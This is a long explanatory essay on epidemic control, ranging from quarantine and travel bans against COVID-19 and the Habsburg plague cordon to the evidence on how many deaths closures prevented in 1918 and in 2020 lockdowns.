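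Keeping an infection out also tends to raise R inside the border. *A modelling approach to estimate the transmissibility of SARS-CoV-2* uses surveys and data on people's behaviour to estimate how fast the virus could have spread in each Australian state, including states with no cases. In April 2020, this potential R was below 1, so an escaped case would probably not have caused a sustained outbreak. As cases disappeared, governments eased restrictions and people became less careful, and by early June it was above 1 in most states. The virus had escaped from quarantine in Victoria in late May, and that state then had a large second wave.

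Both countries therefore needed a second defence of frequent testing, contact tracing and local lockdowns to bring R back down when a case got through. More contagious variants strained both defences. Zachreson and colleagues estimate that if R without any precautions rises from 3 to 6, a vaccine given to all travellers and quarantine workers must be more than 60% effective against transmission to keep the risk from breaches from rising. New Zealand eliminated each outbreak until the Delta variant arrived in August 2021.

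Vaccinating the population, and not only the travellers, made reopening possible. In the same model, with 3,000 arrivals a week of whom 10% are infected, an outbreak becomes more likely than not after about 15 days. That rises to roughly 1,000 days if most people have had a vaccine that blocks transmission well. Vaccines blocked the transmission of Omicron much less well, so New Zealand and Australia reopened knowing that the virus would spread, but with far fewer people likely to die of it.

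### What ordinary travel restrictions achieved

Most countries closed their borders in some form, and most had large epidemics anyway. By 3 April 2020, 96 countries had imposed some kind of border measure (Bates, Moon and colleagues, 2026, *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening*). In Boyd and colleagues' data, 159 of 192 jurisdictions banned arrivals from all regions at some point. These bans usually exempted citizens and often came when the virus was already spreading inside the country.

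The most thorough review of the early evidence is *International travel‐related control measures to contain the COVID‐19 pandemic* (Burns et al., 2021), published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. All 31 studies it included on reducing or stopping cross-border travel were modelling studies. Most predicted some benefit, but the estimated delay to the outbreak ranged from less than one day to 85 days, and the estimated reduction in cases from 1.8% to 97.8%. Burns and colleagues rated nearly all of this evidence as very low certainty, meaning the true effect is likely to differ substantially from the estimates. This rating does not imply that the restrictions had no effect.

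Grépin, Aston and Burns (2023), in *Effectiveness of international border control measures during the COVID-19 pandemic*, combined five such reviews covering 135 studies. Only 12 studies had observed the results of travel restrictions in practice, and none had examined complete closure by itself. Governments usually closed borders in the same weeks as schools and shops, so the effects are hard to separate. Grépin and colleagues conclude that bans on travellers from the first hotspots helped briefly, and that there is little evidence that most later bans helped. Quarantine for all arrivals had the best support, especially when combined with testing. Checking for symptoms did little, much as in Nome and Fiji a century earlier.

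Actual epidemic curves give a somewhat more favourable result. Yang, Sullivan and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of International Travel Controls for Delaying Local Outbreaks of COVID-19*, analysed 165 countries and found that early travel controls delayed the first peak of cases by five weeks on average. Countries that closed early may also have acted early at home, so border controls may not account for the whole delay. The average also combines countries that only slowed the virus with the few that kept it out.

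The reviews contain little evidence about how those few succeeded. Grépin and colleagues point out that a disproportionate share of the observational studies cover places that kept COVID-19 at zero for a time, such as Australia and Singapore. But the reviews included only studies of specific measures, which largely ruled out evaluations of the combined border controls such places used. The reviews are therefore a poor guide to what a nearly closed border can achieve together with quarantine, testing and strong measures at home. According to von Agris, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *WHO's pandemic response recommendations after COVID-19*, WHO's 2019 influenza guidance generally advised against closing borders but allowed small island nations to consider it in a severe pandemic.

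### Counting introductions with viral genomes

When a country bans travel from particular places, the infection can still arrive from somewhere else. In *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions*, McLaughlin, Montoya and colleagues (2025) measured how much this mattered for the five variants Canada targeted with such measures.

Viruses mutate as they spread, so closely related infections have nearly identical genomes. For each variant, McLaughlin and colleagues arranged up to 50,000 published genomes, half of them from Canada, in a family tree. Some countries sequence far more viruses than others, so they sampled each region and month roughly in proportion to its cases. They then inferred the most likely location of the ancestor at each fork. A Canadian branch growing out of a foreign one indicates that somebody brought the virus into Canada.

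To estimate how many introductions a restriction prevented, the researchers compared the number of cases in the targeted country with the number of introductions from it shortly before the restriction began. They assumed this relationship would have continued without the restriction, used it to predict introductions from later case counts, and subtracted the introductions that actually occurred. The last column of the table gives the targeted region's share, over the whole study, of all introductions that led to further known cases in Canada.

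| Variant | Target and measure | Introductions prevented | Target's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | UK: flight ban, 17 days | 97 | 40% |
| Beta | South Africa: screening and quarantine | 5 (possibly none) | 14% |
| Gamma | Brazil: screening and quarantine | none | 52% |
| Delta | India: flight ban, 157 days | 903 | 26% |
| Omicron | Southern Africa: entry ban for foreigners, screening for Canadians | about 10 | about 1% |

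The Omicron ban failed because it targeted southern Africa, where scientists had identified the variant. By then Omicron had already spread around the world, and most of Canada's introductions came from the United States. The Delta ban worked well at first, when India was the source of 95% of the introductions that had spread in Canada. During the ban, India's share fell to 25% as the United States and Europe became the main sources. Other Chinese cities had replaced Wuhan as a source in the same way in 2020. Travellers from India could also enter Canada through a third country if they tested negative.

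McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that the restrictions together prevented about 970,000 diagnosed cases, 700,000 of them Delta. They describe this estimate as an upper bound, and it is probably much too high. For the Delta figure, they extrapolated a relationship from the days before the ban to the next five months. They also assumed that every prevented introduction would have started a separate chain of infections, although many of those chains would have reached the same people.

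The more useful estimate is that the ban reduced introductions from India by about 81%, from a predicted 1,109 to 206. If India had remained the only source, that reduction would have delayed the outbreak by 2.4 doubling times, but the delay was shorter because other sources were growing. Even a few weeks' delay was valuable in the spring of 2021 because Canada was vaccinating people quickly. By May, at least half of the adults in most provinces had received a first dose.

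### Are the successful islands a selected sample?

A search for places that escaped an epidemic will find some, and most of them will have done something that looks like the reason. Markel and colleagues chose their communities because those places had escaped, and they concede that they cannot prove the measures protected any of them. They consider the case strongest for Yerba Buena and possibly Gunnison. Fletcher, a Vermont village of 737 people, had only two cases without closing itself off. The Alaskan sample has a similar problem, since 28 of the 42 local units left too few records to include. Rugged terrain and a lack of snow also kept people from travelling that autumn, and the town of Marshall restricted travel for only two weeks, so some of the eight may have been lucky.

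*Back to the Future*, a review of lessons from 1918, reports that most countries that quarantined ships did not keep influenza out, either because they acted after it had arrived or because infected people without symptoms got through. A typical attempt therefore looks much less promising than American Samoa's. But the successful quarantines avoided these faults, which suggests that luck was not the main reason they worked. Remoteness does not explain the successes either. McLeod and colleagues found only one area in the South Pacific, the remote Lau and Yasawa islands of Fiji, with no reported influenza between 1918 and 1922. Every other remote island that left its harbour open was eventually infected.

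Boyd and colleagues' data allow a better test for COVID-19, because they include the islands that did badly. Islands averaged 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere, so being an island was itself an advantage. Among the islands, those that banned arrivals for longer had fewer excess deaths (a fairly strong correlation of −0.62). The association weakened after adjusting for government corruption, which suggests that some of the benefit came from competent government. Causation may also run partly the other way, because a country that has kept the virus out has more reason to stay closed than one that already has a large epidemic.

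Outside the islands, longer closures were not associated with fewer deaths. Many countries with land borders have too many crossings to watch and too many people who need to cross every day. China, the only one of the five eliminating jurisdictions with long land borders, relied heavily on lockdowns and mass testing inside the country. A state with enough guards and patience can still hold such a border, as the Habsburg monarchy did against plague for more than a century.

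## How did the Habsburg plague border stay in force for more than a century?

The Habsburg monarchy, a central European state ruled from Vienna, guarded its border with the Ottoman Empire against plague from the 1720s to the 1850s. The border ran about 1,800 kilometres from the Adriatic Sea to the Carpathian Mountains. The Ottoman provinces across it, in the Balkans, had plague epidemics in roughly half the years of the eighteenth century. Plague, a bacterial disease that fleas can carry, killed about half of the people who caught it.

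The monarchy had first tried temporary cordons, putting them up when an epidemic approached and taking them down afterwards. They slowed plague but often failed to stop it, and in 1712 the disease reached Vienna. They also interrupted trade, which the government hoped to profit from after a 1718 treaty opened all Ottoman markets to Habsburg merchants. During the epidemic of 1726–27, officials imposed a 21-day quarantine on travellers, and from then on they changed its length without lifting it. *Monitoring migrations* (Pešalj, 2019) argues that this cordon, unlike those elsewhere, was meant to keep traffic moving safely rather than to stop it.

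### Crossing the border

A merchant coming from Belgrade could legally enter only by a road that led to a quarantine station. Guards warned anyone on a side path to turn back and could shoot those who did not. At the station, a physician or surgeon examined new arrivals for symptoms. The director then asked where they had come from, which roads they had taken and whether they had encountered sickness on the way. He turned back people who had been in contact with an infected population.

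The others moved into separate rooms, each with a fireplace and a yard, which they shared at most with people who had arrived on the same day. The surgeon examined them daily from a safe distance. The staff who brought their food could not leave the station either. If a traveller fell ill, he or she went to a hospital and all the others restarted their quarantine. This rule guarded against travellers infecting each other, as some later did in New Zealand's quarantine.

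Goods also went through quarantine. Most physicians believed that plague came from a poisonous vapour, miasma, which clung to some materials but not others. Grain passed freely, and cattle only had to swim through a river or a ditch. Wool, cotton and furs stayed for weeks while servants aired, washed or smoked them. The servants also tested the goods by putting their arms into the bales or sleeping on the furs to see whether they would fall ill. In February 1768, three servants who had slept on sheep fleeces at Zemun, the station opposite Belgrade, caught plague. The miasma theory was wrong, but washing and airing cloth probably removed some of the fleas that carried plague.

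At the end, the director examined the travellers and their belongings once more and issued a certificate of health, which allowed them to continue their journey.

### How long travellers had to stay

The length of quarantine depended on how close the plague was. The table shows the standard lengths and an 1823 estimate of the minimum number of guards needed at each level of alert.

| Alert | Plague in the Ottoman provinces | People, before 1785 | People, from 1785 | Guards |
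|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None reported | 21 days | None | 4,179 |
| Suspicious | Far from the border | 28 days | 10 days | 6,798 |
| Plague | At the border | 42 days or closure | 20 days | 10,066 |

To choose the right level, officials needed to know where the plague was, and many of their informants had reasons to mislead them. Travellers concealed outbreaks to avoid a longer quarantine. In 1759, the Ottoman commander of a town on the Danube tried to suppress news of plague because a closed border would have cost him customs revenue. Other people invented outbreaks. In 1769, false reports of plague along the main road from Belgrade to Istanbul reached Vienna. Merchants stood to gain from such rumours because a longer quarantine raised the price of Ottoman goods.

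The Habsburgs therefore sent their own observers. Envoys in Istanbul and agents in Bucharest reported on disease, and border commanders paid informants to visit towns with reported plague. In November 1755, Johann Paitsch, the director of the station at Pančevo, heard rumours of plague around Niš and Sofia. He sent a villager, Dimo Sifkovith, around the central Balkans disguised as a merchant. Sifkovith carried money to make the disguise convincing, two thirds of it supplied by Greek merchants who wanted to disprove the rumours. He returned in early January and reported no sign of an epidemic.

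Directors and provincial authorities could lengthen the quarantine at once, but a central health board in Vienna made the final decision. The board could set a different level for each part of the border. In 1761, during a plague in Moldavia, the stations facing Moldavia closed, those facing neighbouring Wallachia required 42 days, and those farther west required 28. A uniform rule would have delayed every traveller as long as those arriving from Wallachia. The Habsburg rules also depended less on Ottoman honesty than modern travel bans do on the openness of the countries they target.

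In the 1750s and 1760s, the board often set quarantines longer than the standard lengths. In 1754, travellers entering one province had to wait 56 days although the plague was still far away, and in 1766 the board extended the quarantine for wool and cotton to as much as 168 days. Physicians agreed that symptoms appeared within 21 days, and a law of 1770 restored the 42-day maximum. Adam Chenot, a physician who had watched cases develop in the stations, wanted far shorter stays. The medical faculty in Vienna rejected his plan six times before Emperor Joseph II imposed most of it for people, but not for goods, in 1785. Chenot was about right, since an international conference in 1897 set the maximum incubation period at ten days, according to Stenseth, Dean and Bramanti (2022) in *The End of Plague in Europe*.

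### Who guarded the border between the stations

A few hundred officials ran the stations, which were tens of kilometres apart. Soldiers watched the land in between from towers, each within sight of the next and, in flat country, about fifteen minutes' walk from it. Patrols looked for tracks, and galleys cruised the Sava and the Danube. The 1823 estimate works out at about two guards per kilometre in healthy times and almost six when plague was at the border. Because the guards usually changed every week, the system required about three times as many men in total.

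Few eighteenth-century states could have paid for such a cordon, but the Habsburgs already had the Military Border, a belt of land whose inhabitants farmed plots in return for army service. Its soldiers guarded the cordon unpaid, supplied themselves, built the watchtowers and paid taxes that covered their officers' salaries. Paying 10,000 guards even two kreuzer a day, the allowance the government granted during an epidemic in 1762, would have cost more than 120,000 gulden a year. The stations paid for themselves, and in 1821 their cleaning fees left a surplus of 119,388 gulden.

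The guards could stay permanently because they and their families bore most of the cost. In 1823, the average soldier spent 52 days a year on the cordon in healthy times. In 1817, men in one regiment spent 168 days there and almost 100 more on other duties, which left them little time to farm.

Transylvania, at the eastern end, had no such soldiers at first and relied largely on armed peasants paid by the customs office. Pešalj recounts that a physician who inspected them in 1752 found that they stopped only travellers who did not know the mountain paths. In the 1760s, the government extended the Military Border to Transylvania. But local people also kept slipping across other parts of the border. In the early 1760s, Marin Vojkovics secretly crossed from Zemun to Belgrade several times to persuade a friend to return to his wife. The authorities found out only when the friend came home, and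 they gave Vojkovics fifty lashes.

### Trade kept the cordon acceptable

Quarantine delayed merchants by at least three weeks, and they had to pay fees and buy food and firewood. Yet the number of people passing through Pančevo tripled between the early 1750s and 1768. Short visits declined, but the growth shows that long-distance merchants could tolerate the delay. The realistic alternative was a border that shut completely whenever plague came near. Pešalj treats the growth as a sign that the cordon achieved its purpose, but it is weaker evidence of that than it seems, because demand for Ottoman cotton was rising anyway and nobody knows how much faster traffic would have grown without quarantine.

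Ottoman officials also accepted quarantine as normal practice and objected mainly to closures and to stays of more than 42 days. Habsburg officials tried to accommodate these objections. In July 1756, when there was plague in Wallachia, they kept one station open and closed all the others from Transylvania to the Adriatic. Travellers at the open station went through a trial quarantine before the main one.

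Keeping the border completely shut was much harder, as a closure in 1763 showed. Plague was spreading through Bosnia, and the health board stopped all trade with it. The board expected food shortages but considered them better than an infection. People went hungry in Lika, a poor mountain district that depended on Bosnian grain. After the closure and three bad harvests, only a third of the soldiers in the wider region were fit for service, so the closure had weakened the force that guarded the border.

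In 1768, the board approved markets where people from the two sides could trade without touching. A low fence separated the Ottoman sellers from the Habsburg buyers, an officer supervised, and coins went into warm vinegar before anyone picked them up. Lika could then import food during an epidemic, and its inhabitants had less reason to smuggle.

### When plague got through

The first cordon lasted only until the Habsburgs went to war with the Ottomans in 1737. That October, news of plague in Bosnia reached Vienna, and the authorities drew a second line along the rivers farther north to protect Hungary. As the Habsburg army retreated, it had to move quarantine stations and guard posts repeatedly. In March 1739, plague entered Buda, the Hungarian capital, despite boat patrols and double quarantine. The plague stopped at the edge of Lower Austria, the province around Vienna, only after the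 war ended that September.

In 1740, the government ordered twelve stations along the new border, and by the mid-1750s there were eighteen. Pešalj concludes that the cordon needed peace and a stable border. It had both for most of its existence, since the Habsburg and Ottoman empires were at peace in nine out of ten years of the eighteenth century and did not fight each other in the nineteenth.

In 1795, plague broke out in Srem, the Habsburg district that included the busy crossing at Zemun. The authorities contained the outbreak by the following year. Ten years before the outbreak, Joseph II had abolished quarantine for most travellers in healthy times. That reform may have let the plague in, but a smuggler or a bale of wool could have brought it just as easily. The outbreak shows that the monarchy needed a second defence behind the border, as New Zealand and Australia later did.

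### Did the cordon drive plague out of Europe?

Plague had begun to disappear from Spain, Italy and Portugal in the 1670s, half a century before the cordon existed. The cordon therefore cannot have started plague's retreat, though it may have prevented the disease from returning overland to central Europe. The historian Gunther Rothenberg dated the cordon to 1770, which would mean it could not explain any decline in plague before then. Pešalj objects that 1770 was only the year of the new legal code, and that stations and guards had already been operating for about half a century.

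The most useful comparison is with Dalmatia, a Venetian strip of the Adriatic coast that also bordered Ottoman Bosnia. The Venetians escorted Ottoman caravans to the ports and set up cordons only when they heard of plague. Dalmatia had six epidemics between 1731 and 1784. One came in 1763–64, when plague was also spreading through Bosnia. In September 1764, Empress Maria Theresa ordered prayers of thanks because her own lands had escaped. The comparison is imperfect because Dalmatia was also exposed to infection by sea, but it suggests that a permanent cordon protected better than temporary ones.

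Slack (2021), in *The last great plagues in Europe*, argues that quarantine probably protected most of France from the Marseille epidemic of 1720 and made new epidemics less likely, but no longer thinks it can have banished plague from Europe. The reason is that DNA from old graves suggests some strains had been in western Europe for more than a century. If the bacterium was living in European rodents, border controls could keep out only new arrivals. Researchers still disagree about whether it was. *Phylogeography of the second plague pandemic*, a study of 34 ancient plague genomes, finds that there may have been several such reservoirs in or near Europe. Alfani (2023), in *A step forward toward solving the main mysteries*, considers it reasonable to conclude from the region's climate, rodents and parasites that western and central Europe had none. If so, new epidemics had to come from outside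 and quarantine mattered more.

Some rival explanations concern the disease itself. The same genome study found that late strains had lost a stretch of DNA containing genes linked to virulence. But the last great epidemics, in Marseille and in Moscow in 1770–71, still killed around 30% or more of the inhabitants, so plague remained deadly where it got in. Other researchers point to brick houses and the brown rat, which partly replaced the black rat. Stenseth and colleagues doubt that rats were so important, because no eyewitness reported rats dying in large numbers before a European epidemic.

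A milder strain or a change in climate would also have had to help the Habsburg side of the Sava much more than the Ottoman side, where plague kept returning until about 1840. Housing could have improved more on one side than the other, but the improvements probably came too late to explain plague's earlier retreat in the west. *A PLAGUE*, an essay on the disease's disappearance, quotes Slack making this point about England, where the last epidemics were in the 1660s.

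Quarantine at sea fits the western European pattern better than the cordon does, because ships were the main link between western Europe and Ottoman ports. Venice opened a permanent quarantine station in 1423, and other Mediterranean ports followed. Port quarantine sometimes failed, as it did in Marseille, but a land cordon alone would have left the sea route open.

The Habsburgs made their final retreat from the border controls after the Ottomans introduced their own quarantines in 1838. Plague disappeared from the Balkans in 1840, from Syria in 1842 and from Egypt in 1844. The historian Daniel Panzac credits the new quarantine stations with ending plague in the Balkans. The speed of its disappearance supports this, although the disease may already have been in decline. If Panzac is right, controls inside the Ottoman Empire ended plague in the Balkans within a few years, after a century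 of guarding the empire's border had failed to do so.

### How the cordon ended

Without plague in the Balkans, the cordon had little left to keep out. Imbro Tkalac, who visited it as a boy in the 1830s, wrote later that its main purpose was to stop the smuggling of tobacco, salt, coffee and sugar. Promitzer's *From the “Plague Front” to sanitary buffer states* describes how the monarchy slowly reduced its land quarantines from the 1820s onwards and eventually abolished them. Compulsory checks on everyone crossing the border ended in the 1850s. The government dissolved the Military Border in stages between 1851 and 1881, which also ended the supply of unpaid guards.

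## How many deaths did closures and distancing prevent in 1918 and in the COVID-19 pandemic?

Once an infection is spreading widely behind a border like the Habsburg one, governments have to reduce contact among the people inside it. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, many American cities closed schools, theatres and churches. Early closures roughly halved the peak weekly death rate and probably lowered total deaths by 10% to 30%. In 2020, most governments shut down much of public life to slow COVID-19. Estimates of the deaths prevented in Europe's first wave range from about 6,000 to more than 3 million, mainly because studies compared lockdowns with different alternatives.

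### American cities in 1918

The deadly autumn wave of the 1918 flu broke out around Boston in late August and spread south and west. With no national plan, officials in each city decided what to close and when. Researchers have used the differences between cities to estimate what the closures achieved.

*Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic* (Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch, 2007) examined 19 kinds of measure in 17 cities. Cities that acted early had peak weekly death rates about 50% lower than cities that acted late or not at all, according to *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (2007), a news report from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. Closing schools, churches and theatres seemed to help most.

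Markel, Lipman and colleagues (2007), in *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic*, covered 43 cities with 23 million inhabitants. They searched newspapers and health department records for the dates of school closures, bans on gatherings, and compulsory isolation and quarantine. They measured each city's response time from the day its excess death rate from influenza and pneumonia passed twice the normal death rate from those diseases. In the 21 cities that acted before that day or within six days after it, the median peak was 68 excess deaths per 100,000 people in a week, 46% lower than the 126 in cities that acted later. Their median total over 24 weeks was only 22% lower, at 451 excess deaths per 100,000 compared with 580.

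The strongest correlation in the study (−0.74) is between early action and a later peak, but it is largely an artefact. Markel and colleagues counted the days to the peak from a city's first measure, so acting a week earlier added a week to the count even if the epidemic stayed the same. Their dates give a median of 20 days from the rise in deaths to the peak in the cities that acted early, and about 22 days in the others. This problem does not affect the findings of lower peaks and lower total deaths.

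The averages also hide large differences between cities:

| City | First measure, days after deaths rose | Excess deaths per 100,000, peak week | Excess deaths per 100,000, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 11 before | 90 | 452 |
| St Louis | 1 | 30 | 358 |
| Minneapolis | 6 | 38 | 267 |
| Pittsburgh | 7 | 131 | 807 |
| Philadelphia | 8 | 250 | 748 |
| Denver | 9 | 55 | 631 |
| San Francisco | 11 | 143 | 673 |
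| Grand Rapids | 17 | 15 | 211 |
| St Paul | 35 | 56 | 413 |

St Louis closed its schools and banned gatherings at the same time, and kept both measures for about ten weeks. Pittsburgh banned gatherings almost three weeks before it closed its schools, and lifted the ban about a week after the schools closed. But Grand Rapids acted late and still had the lowest death rate of all 43 cities, so response time explains only part of the variation in death rates.

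### Why total deaths fell less than the peaks

Without a vaccine or lasting restrictions, R falls below 1 only when enough people have become immune through infection. If R starts at 2, that happens once half the population has been infected. Many people are still infectious at that point, so the epidemic continues until about 80% have been infected. Epidemiologists call these later infections overshoot.

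Temporary closures can prevent the overshoot but not the infection of the first 50% of people, because the epidemic grows again if the closures end while fewer than half are immune. In this example, closures can lower infections from 80% to 50% of the population at most, a reduction of a little over a third. This limit does not apply to the peak, which halves if the same infections are spread over twice as many weeks. The calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes that everyone mixes evenly.

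Real closures fell short of this maximum. In *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic*, Bootsma and Ferguson (2007) fitted an epidemic model to weekly deaths in 16 cities and estimated that the measures reduced total deaths by perhaps 10% to 30%. If that range held across the 43 cities where Markel and colleagues counted 115,340 excess deaths, the measures prevented between about 13,000 and 49,000 deaths there.

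Bootsma and Ferguson found that many cities introduced their measures too late and lifted them too early. San Francisco was one of the four cities with the most effective measures, which lowered transmission by up to 30–50%. Yet it introduced them late, had a second peak early in 1919, and ended up with the fifth-highest death rate of the 43 cities.

Cities that combined school closures with bans on gatherings typically kept both in place for only four weeks. At least 19 of the 43 cities had a second peak in deaths, and Markel and colleagues found that none of these peaks came while the city's first set of measures was still in force. This is some of the better evidence that the closures worked, because it compares each city with itself. It is not conclusive, since the closures were so short that a second peak would usually have come after them even if they had no effect. Hatchett and colleagues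 found that cities with a mild first wave were at greater risk of a severe second one, as would be expected if closures had left more people susceptible.

*The medium term impact of non pharmaceutical interventions* (Chapelle, 2020) compared 43 cities over a longer period and found that intensive measures in 1918 were followed by significantly more deaths in later years. Chapelle attributes this to fewer people having acquired immunity. If this is right, studies that stop in February 1919 overstate how many deaths closures permanently prevented.

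The closures may instead have saved lives without preventing much influenza. Most victims died of bacterial pneumonia that followed the influenza, often a week or more after they fell ill. Brundage and Shanks (2008), in *Deaths from Bacterial Pneumonia during 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, suggest that keeping people apart mainly protected influenza patients from other people's bacteria. If so, the limit set by overshoot would not apply to deaths, and the results from 1918 would be a poor guide to diseases that kill in other ways.

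### Cities hit later had more warning

Because the epidemic moved west, officials in western cities could read about the outbreaks in Boston and Philadelphia before their own first cases. They tended to act faster and keep their measures longer. But their residents had also read the news and had more time to prepare, and the virus may have become milder on the way. Any of these could make closures look more effective than they were. Officials also impose more measures where more people are dying, which makes closures look less effective than they were.

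The economist Robert Barro tried to remove this second bias in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic* (2020). He used each city's distance from Boston to predict how long its measures would last, then compared deaths with the predicted duration instead of the actual one. Local deaths cannot change a city's distance from Boston, so officials' reactions to those deaths do not affect the prediction. In 45 cities, longer measures clearly flattened the epidemic. Lengthening them by one standard deviation, a typical difference between cities, lowered the ratio of deaths in the peak week to deaths in the average week by 1.1, from a mean of 4.6.

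For total deaths, the same difference in duration corresponded to a reduction of about 8%, which was not statistically significant. Barro concluded that the closures either ended too soon or mostly delayed deaths. However, his margin of error runs from about 23% fewer deaths to 6% more, which is compatible with most of Bootsma and Ferguson's range. He also warned that distance predicts the measures too weakly in this part of the analysis for the estimate to be reliable. The method also assumes that distance affects deaths only through the measures, which would be false if the virus was milder or residents were more cautious in more distant cities.

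Correia, Luck and Verner (2022) found a larger effect in *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not*. They compared 18 cities that acted both faster and more extensively than the median with 28 that did not. Peak deaths were about 50% lower in the first group, and total excess deaths were 24% to 34% lower. The results held after adjusting for longitude and for the date influenza arrived, so the extra time western cities had to prepare is a less likely explanation. These adjustments cannot account for every difference between cities whose officials acted quickly and those whose officials did not.

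Comparing neighbouring cities avoids most of the problem of warning time. Influenza reached Minneapolis and St Paul at about the same time. Minneapolis closed its schools and banned gatherings in October, while officials in St Paul believed closures would not work and left the city largely open into November. Minneapolis had 35% fewer excess deaths per person than St Paul. This is only one pair of cities, however, and St Paul still did better than most cities that closed earlier.

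Buckles, Coleman and Price, in *Public Health Interventions and Mortality during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, made similar comparisons for four smaller cities in Massachusetts and Ohio that took no measures that autumn. They compared each one with a group of other cities in the same state, weighted so that the group's combined population and earlier death rates resembled its own. The peaks in the cities without measures were 126%, 107%, 97% and 19% higher. In two of the four comparisons, some of the deaths that the closures had at first prevented happened later.

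Deaths in these cities peaked within two weeks of the first closures. Markel and colleagues estimate that people died about ten days after infection, so the closures could have affected only the last days of the rise in deaths. Something else probably caused part of the gap, perhaps that residents of the comparison cities were already keeping their distance.

### What people did without orders

Many people avoided crowds in 1918 whether or not officials told them to. Theatre owners in San Francisco told the board of health that fear of the virus had already cut their takings, by 40% at one theatre, and that closing would cost them little more. Chicago never officially closed its schools, but about 45% of pupils were absent at the height of the epidemic. Bootsma and Ferguson's analysis also suggests that people reduced their contacts when many people around them were dying.

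How well people obeyed the orders is equally uncertain. Markel and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know, according to CIDRAP's *Study says nondrug measures helped in 1918 flu pandemic*. In their data, for example, New York is the fastest city to respond because it ordered isolation and quarantine, but the historian John Barry argues that it probably never seriously enforced the order. Barro's results barely changed when he recalculated them as if New York had done nothing.

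Michael Osterholm, the director of CIDRAP, considered the missing records a serious weakness in the case for closures. Hatchett replied that the outcome mattered more than whether the orders or private caution had produced it. His reply is reasonable if officials want to know whether to repeat a package of closures and warnings, but it does not help them decide whether a warning alone would have been enough.

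Voluntary caution can bias the estimates in either direction. A before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of closures if people would have stayed at home anyway. If people also stay at home in a city without closures, comparing it with a city that had them understates the effect of distancing in both.

### COVID-19: millions of deaths or a few thousand?

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, much of the United States repeated the pattern of 1918. Jalali, Peterson and Galbadage (2020), in *Early COVID-19 Interventions Failed to Replicate 1918 St. Louis vs. Philadelphia Outcomes*, counted 44 states with stay-at-home orders, which lasted seven weeks on average. New York acted late and had a severe first wave. California, Florida and Texas avoided one, but by the end of June 2020, after their orders had ended, they were reporting record numbers of new cases. Because vaccines arrived within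 a year, delaying infections could still save lives.

The most influential high estimate comes from Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*. Testing was scarce, so they inferred past infections in 11 European countries from deaths, then estimated how much each measure had reduced R. In their model, lockdowns reduced R by 81%, and all the measures together prevented about 3.1 million deaths by 4 May 2020.

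This figure depends on two assumptions. The model allowed R to change only on the dates when governments introduced measures, so it attributed any gradual change in behaviour to whichever measure came at about that time. It also assumed that nobody would have changed their behaviour without the measures. The 11 countries had about 375 million inhabitants, so 3.1 million deaths would have been 0.8% of the population within about three months. In 1918 people stayed away from theatres at much lower death rates, so people during the COVID-19 pandemic would hardly have carried on as normal.

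Sweden cast doubt on the first assumption because R fell there without a lockdown. Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, pointed out that the model credited most of Sweden's fall to a ban on public events, which seemed to have achieved little in the other countries. Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2021), in *Effect estimates of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions are non-robust and highly model-dependent*, compared this model with another from the same research group that used data on people's movements. In the second model, R fell before the lockdowns, which then had no consistent effect. Both objections are about which measure lowered R, and neither casts doubt on the fall itself.

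### Separating the measures

Most European governments introduced several measures within a couple of weeks, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, used data from 41 countries, where the order and combination of measures varied more. They estimated these average reductions in R:

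| Measure | Reduction in R |
|---|---|
| Limiting gatherings to 10 people | 42% |
| Closing schools and universities | 38% |
| Closing most non-essential businesses | 27% |
| Ordering people to stay at home, in addition to the above | 13% |

Each measure lowers R by a percentage of what remains after the others, so the first three together lower it by 74% and all four by 77%. If R starts at 2.5, the closures alone bring it to about 0.7, and the epidemic shrinks without a stay-at-home order. If R starts at 3.8, the average in Flaxman and colleagues' model, the closures bring it only to about 1.0, and the order lowers it to 0.9. So an order that adds little on average can still determine whether an epidemic grows or shrinks.

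These estimates also include the effects of some voluntary behaviour, because people may have become more careful when they saw schools close. The uncertainty for each measure is wide. Most countries closed schools and universities at nearly the same time, so Brauner and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two closures.

Reviews of the wider evidence find effects in the same direction but differ on how certain those effects are. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, concluded in *COVID-19: examining the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2023) that studies had repeatedly associated distancing and stay-at-home orders with large reductions in transmission, and stricter measures with larger reductions.

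Ashcroft, McSwiggan and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, were more cautious. Of the 97 British studies they found, 85 were modelling studies, nine were observational and only three tested an intervention directly. The evidence suggested that lockdowns and school measures protected people, but they rated it as low certainty. The best-supported policy, at moderate certainty, was letting the contacts of infected people take tests instead of quarantining. The ratings partly reflect which measures are easy to study, because researchers could test that policy in a trial but nobody assigned lockdowns at random.

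### A meta-analysis that found small effects

In their book *Did Lockdowns Work?* (2023), the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke reached a far lower figure by combining studies that compared death rates between places with stricter and looser rules. They estimate that the lockdowns of spring 2020 reduced COVID-19 deaths by 3.2%, or about 6,000 deaths in Europe and 4,000 in the United States. They argue that most people protected themselves voluntarily, so compulsion added little.

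Much of the gap between 6,000 and 3.1 million arises because the two studies used different baselines. Herby, Jonung and Hanke compared typical lockdowns with the lightest policies in Europe, such as Sweden's, which still included a ban on large gatherings. Flaxman and colleagues compared all measures with a scenario in which governments imposed none and people took no precautions of their own. The higher figure therefore includes any deaths prevented by the lighter policies and by voluntary precautions, which the lower figure leaves out.

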